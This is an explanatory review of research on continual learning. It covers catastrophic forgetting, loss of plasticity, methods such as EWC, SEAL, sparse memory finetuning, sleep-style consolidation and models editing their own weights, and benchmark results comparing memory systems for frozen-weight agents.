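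In the two-weight model, *F* = (1, 1). With λ = 1, training minimises ½(*w*₁ − 3)² + ½(*w*₁ − 1)² + ½(*w*₂ − 1)² and stops at (2, 1). The model then answers 3 to A, where 2 is right, and 2 to B, where 3 is right. In general, A's answer is off by 2/(1 + λ) and B's by 2λ/(1 + λ). These errors always add up to 2, so changing λ only moves error from one task to the other.

To solve both tasks, *w*₂ has to fall by as much as *w*₁ rises. Training on B doesn't push *w*₂ in either direction, and the EWC penalty holds it at 1. EWC protects each weight separately, so it penalizes a change in one weight even when a change in another compensates for it. The off-diagonal entries of the full Fisher matrix account for this compensation. With the full matrix, the penalty becomes ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)², which is A's own loss, and training reaches (3, −1). But the full matrix for a billion weights has a billion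 billion entries, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only the diagonal.

The diagonal is enough when tasks depend on different weights. If task A had used the input (0, 1), *F* would have been (0, 1), and *w*₁ could have moved to 3 without penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in one fixed random order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task soon after the second began. When every weight was held near its old value with equal strength, the network forgot much less but couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned each new task while keeping the old ones, and its error rate grew only modestly over a long sequence of tasks.

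They also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games, switching between games. They scored each game from 0 for random play to a cap of 1 for human level, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. The network learned several games with EWC, but scored lower than ten separate networks would have. This network also had replay buffers for recent play and a few weights reserved for each game, so the result was not due to EWC alone. When the researchers added noise to weight combinations that the method rated as irrelevant, the score still fell. They concluded that the method underestimated how much some weights mattered.

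Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* in a paper with the same title. They confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that networks trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) forget much less than networks given plain training, but learn new tasks slightly less efficiently.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can keep all its old data and still get worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues call this "loss of plasticity". They demonstrated it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by training a network to tell two kinds of object apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the network went through them 250 times. The tasks do not get harder, so a falling score means the network is learning less well.

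On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. The pattern held for many network designs and settings.

A second experiment separated this problem from forgetting. The network began with five classes of images and received five more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on all the old classes, so it had no need to remember them without practice. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot improved at walking over about 3 million training steps. It then got worse, although the floor never changed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

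Many units in these networks had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near copies of each other. The weights had also grown large in several of the experiments. Training starts from small random weights, which give the units varied roles, and the usual procedure does not restore that variety once it is lost.

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, adds one operation to ordinary training. For each hidden unit the program keeps a running score of its usefulness:

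*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 · |*h*| · Σₖ|*w*ₖ|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the *w*ₖ are its outgoing weights. Every so often the program picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. With zero outgoing weights, the new unit does not disturb the network's existing answers. Its score is also zero, so the program exempts it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the 100-class experiment, the program replaced about one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512, and the network lost no plasticity.

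Penalising large weights, a simpler method, also preserved plasticity over at least 5,000 of the photograph tasks. But popular techniques such as the Adam optimiser and dropout made the loss of plasticity worse.

These results give weaker support to Sutton's claim that ideas behind this method can entirely cure catastrophic forgetting. The paper, which Sutton co-wrote, distinguishes loss of plasticity from forgetting. The 100-class experiment kept supplying the old data, and the photograph experiment never retested old pairs. Replacing the least useful units should limit the damage to old knowledge, but ordinary training still changes all the other units.

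### Should a learner retain everything?

Most of this research assumes that the ideal learner would do well on every task it has ever met. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They judge a learner by its error on the task it currently faces, averaged over its lifetime, and show that retaining everything can make a learner do worse by this measure.

Tasks A and B above are compatible, since one pair of weights solves both. Suppose instead that the correct output for the input (1, 0) used to be 1 and is now 3, as when a country changes its prime minister. Training on old and new examples together gives *w*₁ = 2, which is wrong for both past and present. Training on only the new examples would give the correct present answer.

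Lanzillota and colleagues compare a learner that trains on all tasks so far with one that starts from fresh weights at each new task. The advantage of retaining is

(δ_fresh − δ_joint) − *I*

where δ is the average extra error while a learner is still adjusting to a task, and *I* is how much worse the joint learner does once both have settled. The fresh learner usually has the larger δ, because it starts with nothing. But δ is an average over the task, so it shrinks as tasks get longer, while *I* does not. If *I* is positive, there is a task length beyond which starting afresh wins. For example, if a fresh start costs 60 more units of error in total and the joint learner's compromise costs 0.02 per step, the two break even at 3,000 steps.

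The experiments fit this account. On photographs of ten kinds of object whose appearance changed gradually from 2004 to 2014, the joint learner averaged 68.1% accuracy over its lifetime and the fresh learner 46.5%. When each period lasted four times as long, the gap shrank from about 22 percentage points to 10. On a sequence of five unrelated image collections, the fresh learner scored 47% and the joint learner 43%. The fresh learner also did better on ten robot-arm tasks, succeeding 51% of the time against 27%, though results varied widely between runs.

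In a simulation where the right answer drifted at random, a learner that trained only on recent tasks did best when it trained on the last 173 tasks, if each task lasted one step. When each task lasted 1,000 steps, it did best when it trained on only the current one.

Lanzillota and colleagues claim only that full retention is not always best, and they accept it as the standard where memory matters for its own sake. Their claim applies to even fewer cases in language models. The fresh learner discards everything it knew, but a language model still needs its knowledge of English when it has a new client. Old tasks also come back, as when last year's client returns with the same July financial year. The argument applies best to superseded facts, and even there the conflict may come from missing information. If a third input is 0 for the old period and 1 for the new, the weights *w*₁ = 1 and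 *w*₃ = 2 give both answers correctly. A language model often has a date or a firm's name in its context that could distinguish the old case from the new one in the same way.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a language model forgets seems to depend on how it learns the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on answers from other sources with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They trained Alibaba's 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting between models that were equally good at the new task. They tested the language models for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge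 and programming.

Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with a loss of old abilities, and on mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

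KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(*y*|*x*) · log [π₀(*y*|*x*) / π(*y*|*x*)],

averaged over the new task's questions *x*. Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and the retrained model give to each answer *y*. The measure is zero if the two models answer alike. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% among the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when the researchers weighted each change by its Fisher importance as EWC does.

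Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 40% of the time, correctly in another wording 10% of the time, and wrongly 50% of the time. If training keeps only its correct answers, the two wordings end up at 80% and 20%. If a teacher instead demonstrates only the rarer wording, the model ends up using it every time. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further from the original. The divergence from the new model to the old is log 2, or 0.69, for the first and log 10, or 2.3, for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers this way gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original, and that in a simplified setting reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution available.

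The proof and the prediction use slightly different quantities because they take the KL divergence between the two models in opposite directions. The proof uses KL(π ‖ π₀), which explained 93% of the variation in the image experiment, so the difference probably matters little.

Two further tests support the explanation. In the image experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it pushes the model away from wrong answers, as Lai and colleagues had proposed that year. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while adding wrong answers to training on outside data did not help. The benefit seems to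 come from training on answers the model itself produced.

This limits learning on the job. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer the model sometimes gives, and a model trained before an election may never produce the new prime minister's name. Someone has to supply new facts from outside. The experiment with chosen labels suggests that writing them in words close to the model's own would help, though Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this on facts.

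### From small networks to large models

The two-weight example and the digit experiments show how forgetting happens, but they are a poor guide to how much a large model will forget. Shuffled digits are nearly a worst case because each task makes the previous arrangement of pixels useless. A language model starts with broad knowledge, and most new training reuses much of it.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after further training in nearly 30 cases, on 12 public benchmarks. Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that scores 80% both times may have lost a tenth of its correct answers and gained as many others. The researchers therefore counted the individual questions that went from right to wrong, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. For questions with four options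 and 80% accuracy both times, the expected share is (0.2/3) × 0.2, or about 1.3% of the questions.

The researchers found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than earlier research on continual learning had suggested. Knowledge of culture suffered most in general-purpose training, while mathematics often improved. Some apparent forgetting was only a change in how the models answered. For example, when asked who was president of the United States, a model retrained on code might answer and then continue into program code, which made the answer hard to extract. The method may also overstate forgetting because the models generated answers with some randomness, so an unsure model could change its answer without having lost any knowledge.

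Harmon and colleagues treat reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning together because they saw similar forgetting from both. This seems to conflict with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, but the existing models that Harmon and colleagues surveyed also differed in their data and amount of training, which could hide the effect of the method. The controlled comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is therefore better evidence about the cause, though the survey is better evidence about how much the choice of method matters in practice.

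Knowledge tests can also miss damage to a model's other abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material and tracked a much wider range of behaviour. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a test of knowledge and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. General penalties on change reduced the forgetting only by also reducing the new learning, as λ does in the two-weight model.

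It is unclear whether making models larger solves the problem. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forgot less, Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, and an earlier study by Luo and colleagues found that forgetting grew with size. Shenfeld and colleagues say their own result has not been tested on the largest models.

The biggest gap is in the number of updates. The language-model studies mostly cover one or two rounds of further training, while the ImageNet networks had lost their plasticity by the 2,000th task. A model that updated its weights every hour would pass 2,000 updates in 12 weeks. An hourly update may change the weights much less than learning a new pair of classes from scratch. Dohare and colleagues found in a digit experiment that larger networks lost less plasticity, although even the largest lost some. They did not test language models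 because a systematic study would have cost too much.

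## Laboratory methods for changing weights after training

Replay and weight penalties limit forgetting by changing what training optimises. More recent methods for language models rewrite the training text, change only a few weights, update parts of the network at different speeds, or skip training and edit the weights directly. All of them are still at the research stage, and the largest model in these studies has 27 billion weights.

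### Training on self-written study notes

Fine-tuning a model on a passage teaches it little about the passage. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on single passages from SQuAD, a reading test, then asked it questions without showing it the passage. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before fine-tuning.

The SEAL method has the model write its own training text. Given a passage, the model lists things that follow from it. If the passage says a bridge opened in 1932 and closed forty years later, the list might include "The bridge closed in 1972". In MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger compares this text to a study sheet. A program then fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list, using a low-rank adapter, and the model answers questions about the passage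 without seeing it.

An outer loop of reinforcement learning teaches the model to write more useful lists. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five lists. The program trains three fresh copies of the model on each list, tests them on questions about the passage, and keeps the list whose copies did best. It then fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winning lists, which makes the model more likely to write lists of that kind. Zweiger and colleagues ran two such rounds. Each round involved training 750 copies and took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips.

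| Training text | Correct, one passage at a time | Correct, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's list, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

On single passages, adding a list written by the model helped about as much as then training the model to write better lists. With 200 passages together, the lists it wrote before this training produced most of the gain. On single passages, SEAL led GPT-4.1 by only about seven of the 974 questions.

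Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. A 1-billion-weight Llama model chose how to train itself, including the learning rate and whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. The researchers had selected the eight test puzzles because this model could solve them with the right settings, and it solved all eight with settings chosen by people. The result shows that a small model can learn to configure its own training, but it is little evidence of whether SEAL helps with harder puzzles.

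To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model eight passages in a row, updated it after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on those declined gradually but did not collapse completely. SEAL has no protection against forgetting, though the researchers suggest that the reward could penalise lists that harm earlier knowledge.

SEAL has been trained only on passages that came with questions and correct answers, which the outer loop needs to tell a good list from a bad one. Once the model has learned to write lists, it can study a new document without questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues propose that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, which would let the outer loop run on ordinary documents. But a model that misread the passage would then reward itself for repeating the mistake.

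SEAL appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and other researchers have built on it. *STABLE* (2025) uses its published code for another continual-learning method. The nearest thing to a replication is in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues at Google. They followed the same SQuAD procedure and reported 46.7% for SEAL on single passages and 43.2% on 200 passages together. Their untrained model scored 31.9%, not the published 32.7%, which suggests that they reran the experiment rather than copying the numbers. They were presenting a rival method and had no reason to flatter SEAL, so the close match is fairly good evidence that the SQuAD result is real.

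### Changing only a few weights

A low-rank adapter changes the output of every layer it is attached to, so it can still disturb unrelated knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to make much more local changes. They used a 1.3-billion-weight model in which a "memory layer" of a million slots replaced one ordinary layer. For each token, the layer runs four lookups in parallel, each selecting the 32 slots that best match the input, and combines the contents of the selected slots. These contents are weights, so training can change each slot separately.

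Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot *i* by how specific it is to the new text:

score(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σⱼ *c*(*j*)] · log[(*B* + 1) / (*b*(*i*) + 1)]

Here *c*(*i*) is the number of times the new text uses the slot, *B* is the number of batches of general web text in a reference set, and *b*(*i*) is the number of those batches that use the slot. Search engines use the same formula, TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

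If the reference set has 1,000 batches, a slot that receives 5% of the new text's lookups but is also used by every reference batch scores 0.05 × log(1001/1001), or zero. A slot that receives only 1% of the lookups but is used by just nine reference batches scores 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. The program therefore trains the second slot and not the first. In the main experiment, it trained the 500 highest-scoring slots for each new fact and froze everything else.

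In that experiment, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using many paraphrases of each, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with a low-rank adapter, but by only 11% with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. It also forgot less with the sparse method in a second experiment, where it learned from 1,824 paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, one at a time.

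The 11% figure depends partly on the choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns the slopes of the loss into changes to the weights. Lin and colleagues used a simpler optimiser for the sparse method than for the other two, because each method performed best with the optimiser chosen for it. When all three used the same optimiser, the sparse method still led to less forgetting, but by a smaller margin.

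The method protects only the abilities that the reference text draws on. When the researchers used the trivia facts as the reference set, the model lost more of its general knowledge. To preserve a model's refusals of dangerous requests, a developer would presumably have to include such requests in the reference set. Lin and colleagues could not test this because their model had only been pretrained and had no safety training.

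These are by far the longest update sequences of the methods here, but the material was again prepared and correct. The tests also covered only facts, which a system could look up in a database instead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their larger aim is to help agents improve at tasks such as programming, where a past mistake may be hard to retrieve and apply.

Few existing models have memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add them after pretraining, so developers can use the method without pretraining a new model. The paper reports that sparse updates caused little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning taught the model little and severely damaged its mathematical reasoning. These results support the basic idea but do not exactly replicate the earlier work, because the paper used different models and added a new way to choose memory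 slots.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Google researchers have tried to protect old knowledge by changing some parts of a network less often than others. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduced the approach along with an architecture called Hope. Hope adds a chain of blocks between the context, which changes with every token, and the frozen weights. The blocks update at different intervals, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens.

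A block with interval *C* keeps its weights fixed for *C* tokens while the program adds up the changes that those tokens call for. It then applies them together:

θ ← θ − Σₜ ηₜ · ∂*L*ₜ/∂θ

The sum runs over the last *C* tokens, and the loss *L* can come from predicting each next token, as in pretraining. Suppose an agent spends 1,200 tokens on an unusual client. The fastest block updates during that work and adapts to it. The slowest block updates only after 10,000 tokens, and this client accounts for about an eighth of them, so a single odd case has less influence on it.

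The Hope researchers regard forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity, since a network with a fixed number of weights has to lose something to store something new. Slower updates don't remove that limit. In their later work on sleep, Behrouz and colleagues say that Hope can postpone forgetting but still has to fit everything into the same space. They add that Hope mainly strengthens memories it happens to use again and doesn't relate new knowledge to old knowledge outside the current context.

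### Sleep and dreaming

To get around these limits, Behrouz and colleagues add a period in which the model takes no new input and reorganises what it has learned. A version of their paper has been public since September 2025, but the method attracted wide attention only after Google described it in a post on 27 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, viral accounts claimed that the model makes itself smarter. Google's post, however, says the model works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people.

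Sleep begins with consolidation, which moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one before the fast block's next update can erase it. The program computes the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet. It keeps the current model as a teacher and makes a second version, the student, with the fast block's new weights and an extra "expert" in the slower block. An expert is a small sub-network that the model can switch on for only some inputs. The program trains only this new expert until the student behaves like the teacher. Then it applies the update and clears the temporary experts that the fast block built up during earlier sleeps to free their space.

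The new expert is low-rank, which keeps it small. A full matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 expert instead uses two matrices, one that reduces the 4,096 numbers to 16 and one that expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. All the older weights in the slower block stay frozen, so the transfer cannot overwrite them.

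The student learns partly from text it writes itself, and the teacher's probabilities for each token show where it went wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues found that similar training, on a model's own answers, causes less forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues noticed that a student trained this way had the knowledge but did not use it well, so they added an exercise. The student completes passages that the teacher wrote and earns a reward for matching their meaning and wording.

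"Dreaming", the other stage of sleep, extends SEAL. With a document in its context, the model generates several pieces of training text. Each time, the program also switches on a random, unrelated expert to try to connect separate areas of knowledge. The program keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones for variety, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy improves on the test questions, the program trains the model to produce more text like the one that helped.

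On the SQuAD test, the full method answered 48.9% of questions correctly for single passages and 46.2% for 200 together, two to three points more than SEAL in the same experiment. Without dreaming, the scores fell to 35.7% and 36.2%. Most of the gain in factual knowledge therefore comes from self-written training text, which SEAL already had, and the new experts add less. Leaving out the random expert lowered the scores by only 0.9 points on single passages and 1.5 on 200. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) gives some separate support for mixing subjects. In tests on two other systems, synthetic data brought a measurable benefit only when it connected different fields and the trainable part was large enough.

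A translation test gives better evidence about forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not seen in pretraining, and had them translate both into English. A model using ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains when it studied one language after the other. After the same sequence, a version of Hope with three stages of consolidation translated almost as well as when it had studied each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages.

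However, two languages are a very short sequence, and the model trained on the 200 SQuAD passages in one run, not one after another. Hope also did best at sorting text into a growing list of categories. Gains in competition mathematics were uneven. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 73.8% to 79.2% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on those from 2025. All the models learned from prepared documents and tasks, not from conversations with users. Search Engine Journal found no replication by an outside group and no figure for how much computing a sleep phase requires.

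It is also unclear how long a model could keep adding experts. Every block except the slowest can pass its knowledge to a slower one and reuse the space. Behrouz and colleagues create the spare experts in advance and activate them when needed, so a model that slept every night would eventually run out of them. The developer would then have to enlarge the model or decide what it should forget.

Consolidation also makes a false fact much harder to correct once it reaches the slower weights, as Search Engine Journal points out.

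### A model that edits weights directly

SEAL, sparse fine-tuning and sleep all rely on training to decide how each weight should change. In the two-weight example, someone who could see both tasks could solve two equations and set the weights to (3, −1) without any training. Nobody can do this for billions of weights, but a capable model might find a faulty part of a network and work out better values for its weights.

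Takehi, Khattab and colleagues at MIT described an edit to a trained model's weights in a blog post on 2 November 2026. According to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit seems to have removed a fault that stopped the model from using skill it already had, and probably added little new mathematical skill. Astra stopped one small model from endlessly repeating itself, but it could not improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely has that problem.

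Two weeks later, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model had improved itself in this way. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers to practice problems, and a workspace where it could write Python code but not use training tools. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. At the end of the session, it either submitted the edit or withdrew it.

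In the best session, accuracy on 490 mathematics problems that the model had not seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times reports that the researchers describe eight sessions under this procedure, in which the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The other two submitted edits gained 4.0 and 0.5 percentage points, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. If a withdrawal counts as no change, the average gain over the eight sessions was about 1.4 points. Two earlier sessions also produced no submission. A developer could run many sessions and keep only the best edit, but would need to test it on new problems, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

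Fan and colleagues also overwrote part of one of the model's 64 layers with random noise, until the model could solve almost no problems. They told it only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged block and wrote new values without reading the originals. The model worked only with text problems during the repair, but the repaired copy regained 83% of the original accuracy on six sets of image problems. This result is more impressive because a change that helped only with the practice problems would probably not restore performance on images.

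Smaller models in the same family failed at self-editing. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight versions damaged themselves with random changes. Only the largest of the four sizes succeeded, so it is too early to say how the ability grows with scale.

The experiment is also not yet continual learning. Every session started again from the original weights, so the researchers did not test two successive edits, and the model worked from prepared problems with graded answers. By 26 November, The Rio Times had found no independent replication. The edits have the practical advantage of being code that a person can read and undo. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve each new version after tests "for safety as well as for the task", but their own tests measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers.

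### What a product would need

Before any of these methods could run in a product, researchers would have to show that it can learn from ordinary use. In the experiments, they supplied facts they knew were correct or a way to grade the model's answers. A bookkeeper who corrects a chatbot supplies neither, and her correction may be wrong or apply only to her own firm. A convincing trial would use months of real corrections, including mistaken and malicious ones, and measure how often the model learned the right lessons and rejected bad corrections.

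The trial would need far more updates than most of these studies attempted. A model updated every night would go through 365 updates a year, whereas SEAL's scores on earlier passages were falling within eight. Lin and colleagues made well over 365 updates, but they taught facts to a small model. Someone would have to repeat their result with skills, on a large model that has been through post-training. The tests should cover the earliest and latest lessons, as well as unrelated abilities.

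Updating a separate model for each user may be affordable, at least if the models are small. Training and testing one SEAL update to a 7-billion-weight model takes about 30 seconds on two H100 chips. At that rate, daily updates for a million users would keep roughly 350 pairs of chips busy around the clock, which is expensive but possible for a large company. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model a hundred times larger would need about 35,000 pairs. The company would then have a strong reason to update one shared model instead, despite the risk of spreading one user's mistake to everyone.

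The method would also need a dependable way to reject a bad update. It is encouraging that in some sessions Fan and colleagues' model withdrew its edit and stayed as it was when it found no improvement worth submitting. Sleep could allow a similar check if the developer tested the consolidated model before returning it to use. It would then resemble frequent batch updating. But Hope's fast blocks would still change during the day, so the developer would also have to test how much they can change between sleeps.

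Even a safe and affordable update would have to be more useful than a written note. An update is most likely to be more useful when the lessons are hard to put into words or too numerous to fit in the context, such as a video editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. None of these four lines of research has yet tested that kind of learning.

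## Benchmarks that compare weight updates with notes and long contexts

If a model can learn as much from notes and a long context as from a weight update, frozen weights matter little to its users. Most AI benchmarks cannot show whether it can, because they do not measure learning. The model gets each problem separately, with no record of earlier ones, and its score is the share it solves. A model that improves with practice can therefore get the same score as one that does not.

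### Why the tasks must be related

Letting a model keep its transcript while it works through an existing benchmark would not be a good test of continual learning, as Parth Asawa of UC Berkeley explained in a talk, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). On the AIME mathematics competition, solving the first problem hardly helps with the second, so flat scores could mean either that the model failed to learn or that there was nothing to learn.

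*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) therefore introduces new task sequences in which earlier tasks reveal something that later tasks need. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction of that budget it saves. It can't know from pretraining that electronics prices are in cents, but if it discovers this on question 3, it can use it on question 12. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

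The other five sequences involve fixing bugs in one codebase, tracking radio transmitters that stop transmitting for long periods, estimating patients' survival from inconsistent studies, playing poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness, and forecasting furniture sales. They range from 12 to 120 tasks. For each design, two or three specialists judged whether the work was realistic and whether experience should help.

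### Measuring gain

Asawa and colleagues run each system through a sequence in two ways. In one, it keeps whatever it has stored from earlier tasks. In the other, the program wipes everything after each task. The gain on task *t* is the difference between the two scores:

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ(with experience) − *r*ₜ(without experience)

Suppose a strong model needs six queries for a typical database question without experience and five with it. Its score rises from 0.60 to 0.67, a gain of 0.07. A weaker model needs 12 queries without experience and six with it, so its score rises from 0.20 to 0.60, a gain of 0.40. The weaker model has learned much more, although the strong model still does the work slightly better.

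To compare different kinds of task, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement, which is the maximum score minus the score without experience. If the maximum is 1, the strong model achieves 0.07/0.40, or about 17% of its possible gain, and the weaker model achieves 0.40/0.80, or 50%. A system can still get a high gain by starting with a low score, so the researchers also report a "reward" that compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience.

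A system's benchmark score can improve even if the system did not learn the intended lesson. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested agents on four related research tasks with notes from earlier work. The notes raised the score of an agent using Claude Sonnet by 14.7 points, but shuffled notes that no longer matched the task raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the original notes added 5.0 points and the shuffled notes added 4.8. Four tasks are a small sample, but the specific lessons in the notes probably contributed little. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists longer contexts and extra computation as other possible causes of an apparent memory benefit.

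### Full transcripts and organised notes

All 12 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested have frozen weights. The simplest keep the full transcript of earlier tasks in the context window. "Notepad" systems rewrite a page of notes as they work. Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook of advice and edits it after each task. Claude Code and a similar agent, Codex, condense long transcripts.

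Snorkel AI, a data company, helped develop *Continual Learning Bench* and hosts its leaderboard. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems as the June paper, but several scores had changed.

| System and model | Reward, leaderboard | Gain, leaderboard | Gain, June paper (95% interval) | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
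| Full transcript, GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Full transcript, Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Full transcript, Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.5% | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $8 |
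| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | 14.6% | $27 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13 |
| Full transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6% | 3.6% | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

Every system gained something from experience, but the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. That fraction may understate how well the systems learned, because some of the possible gain may be unachievable. No system learned much on the patient studies. Specialists judged that task learnable, but Snorkel AI was still working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

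Generally stronger models did not always learn more. With full transcripts, Sonnet gained more than Opus, and the cheap Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash also had the higher reward, so a worse start alone does not explain its larger gain.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms systems built to manage memory, but their results better support a weaker claim, that elaborate memory is often not worth its price. ACE, for example, cost more than three times as much as the full transcript with the same model and gained less than half as much. The stronger conclusion is fairly clear for Sonnet, which gained more from the full transcript than from a notepad. But GPT-5.4 gained at least as much with Mem0 as with the full transcript, at the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad, although both differences are within the margin of error.

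*SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models. Separate memory systems did not reliably beat the agent's built-in memory.

### How the systems fail to learn

Many failures on Continual Learning Bench came from early beliefs that a system didn't revise. Although the software announces the database migration, some agents kept relying on the old structure even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In the sales task, an agent forecast too many bed frames for New York, lowered its forecast, and learned that the new number was too low. It then went back to its first number instead of trying one in between. At about the fifteenth patient study, another agent dismissed useful definitions because it thought they belonged to a different set of studies, but there was no such set.

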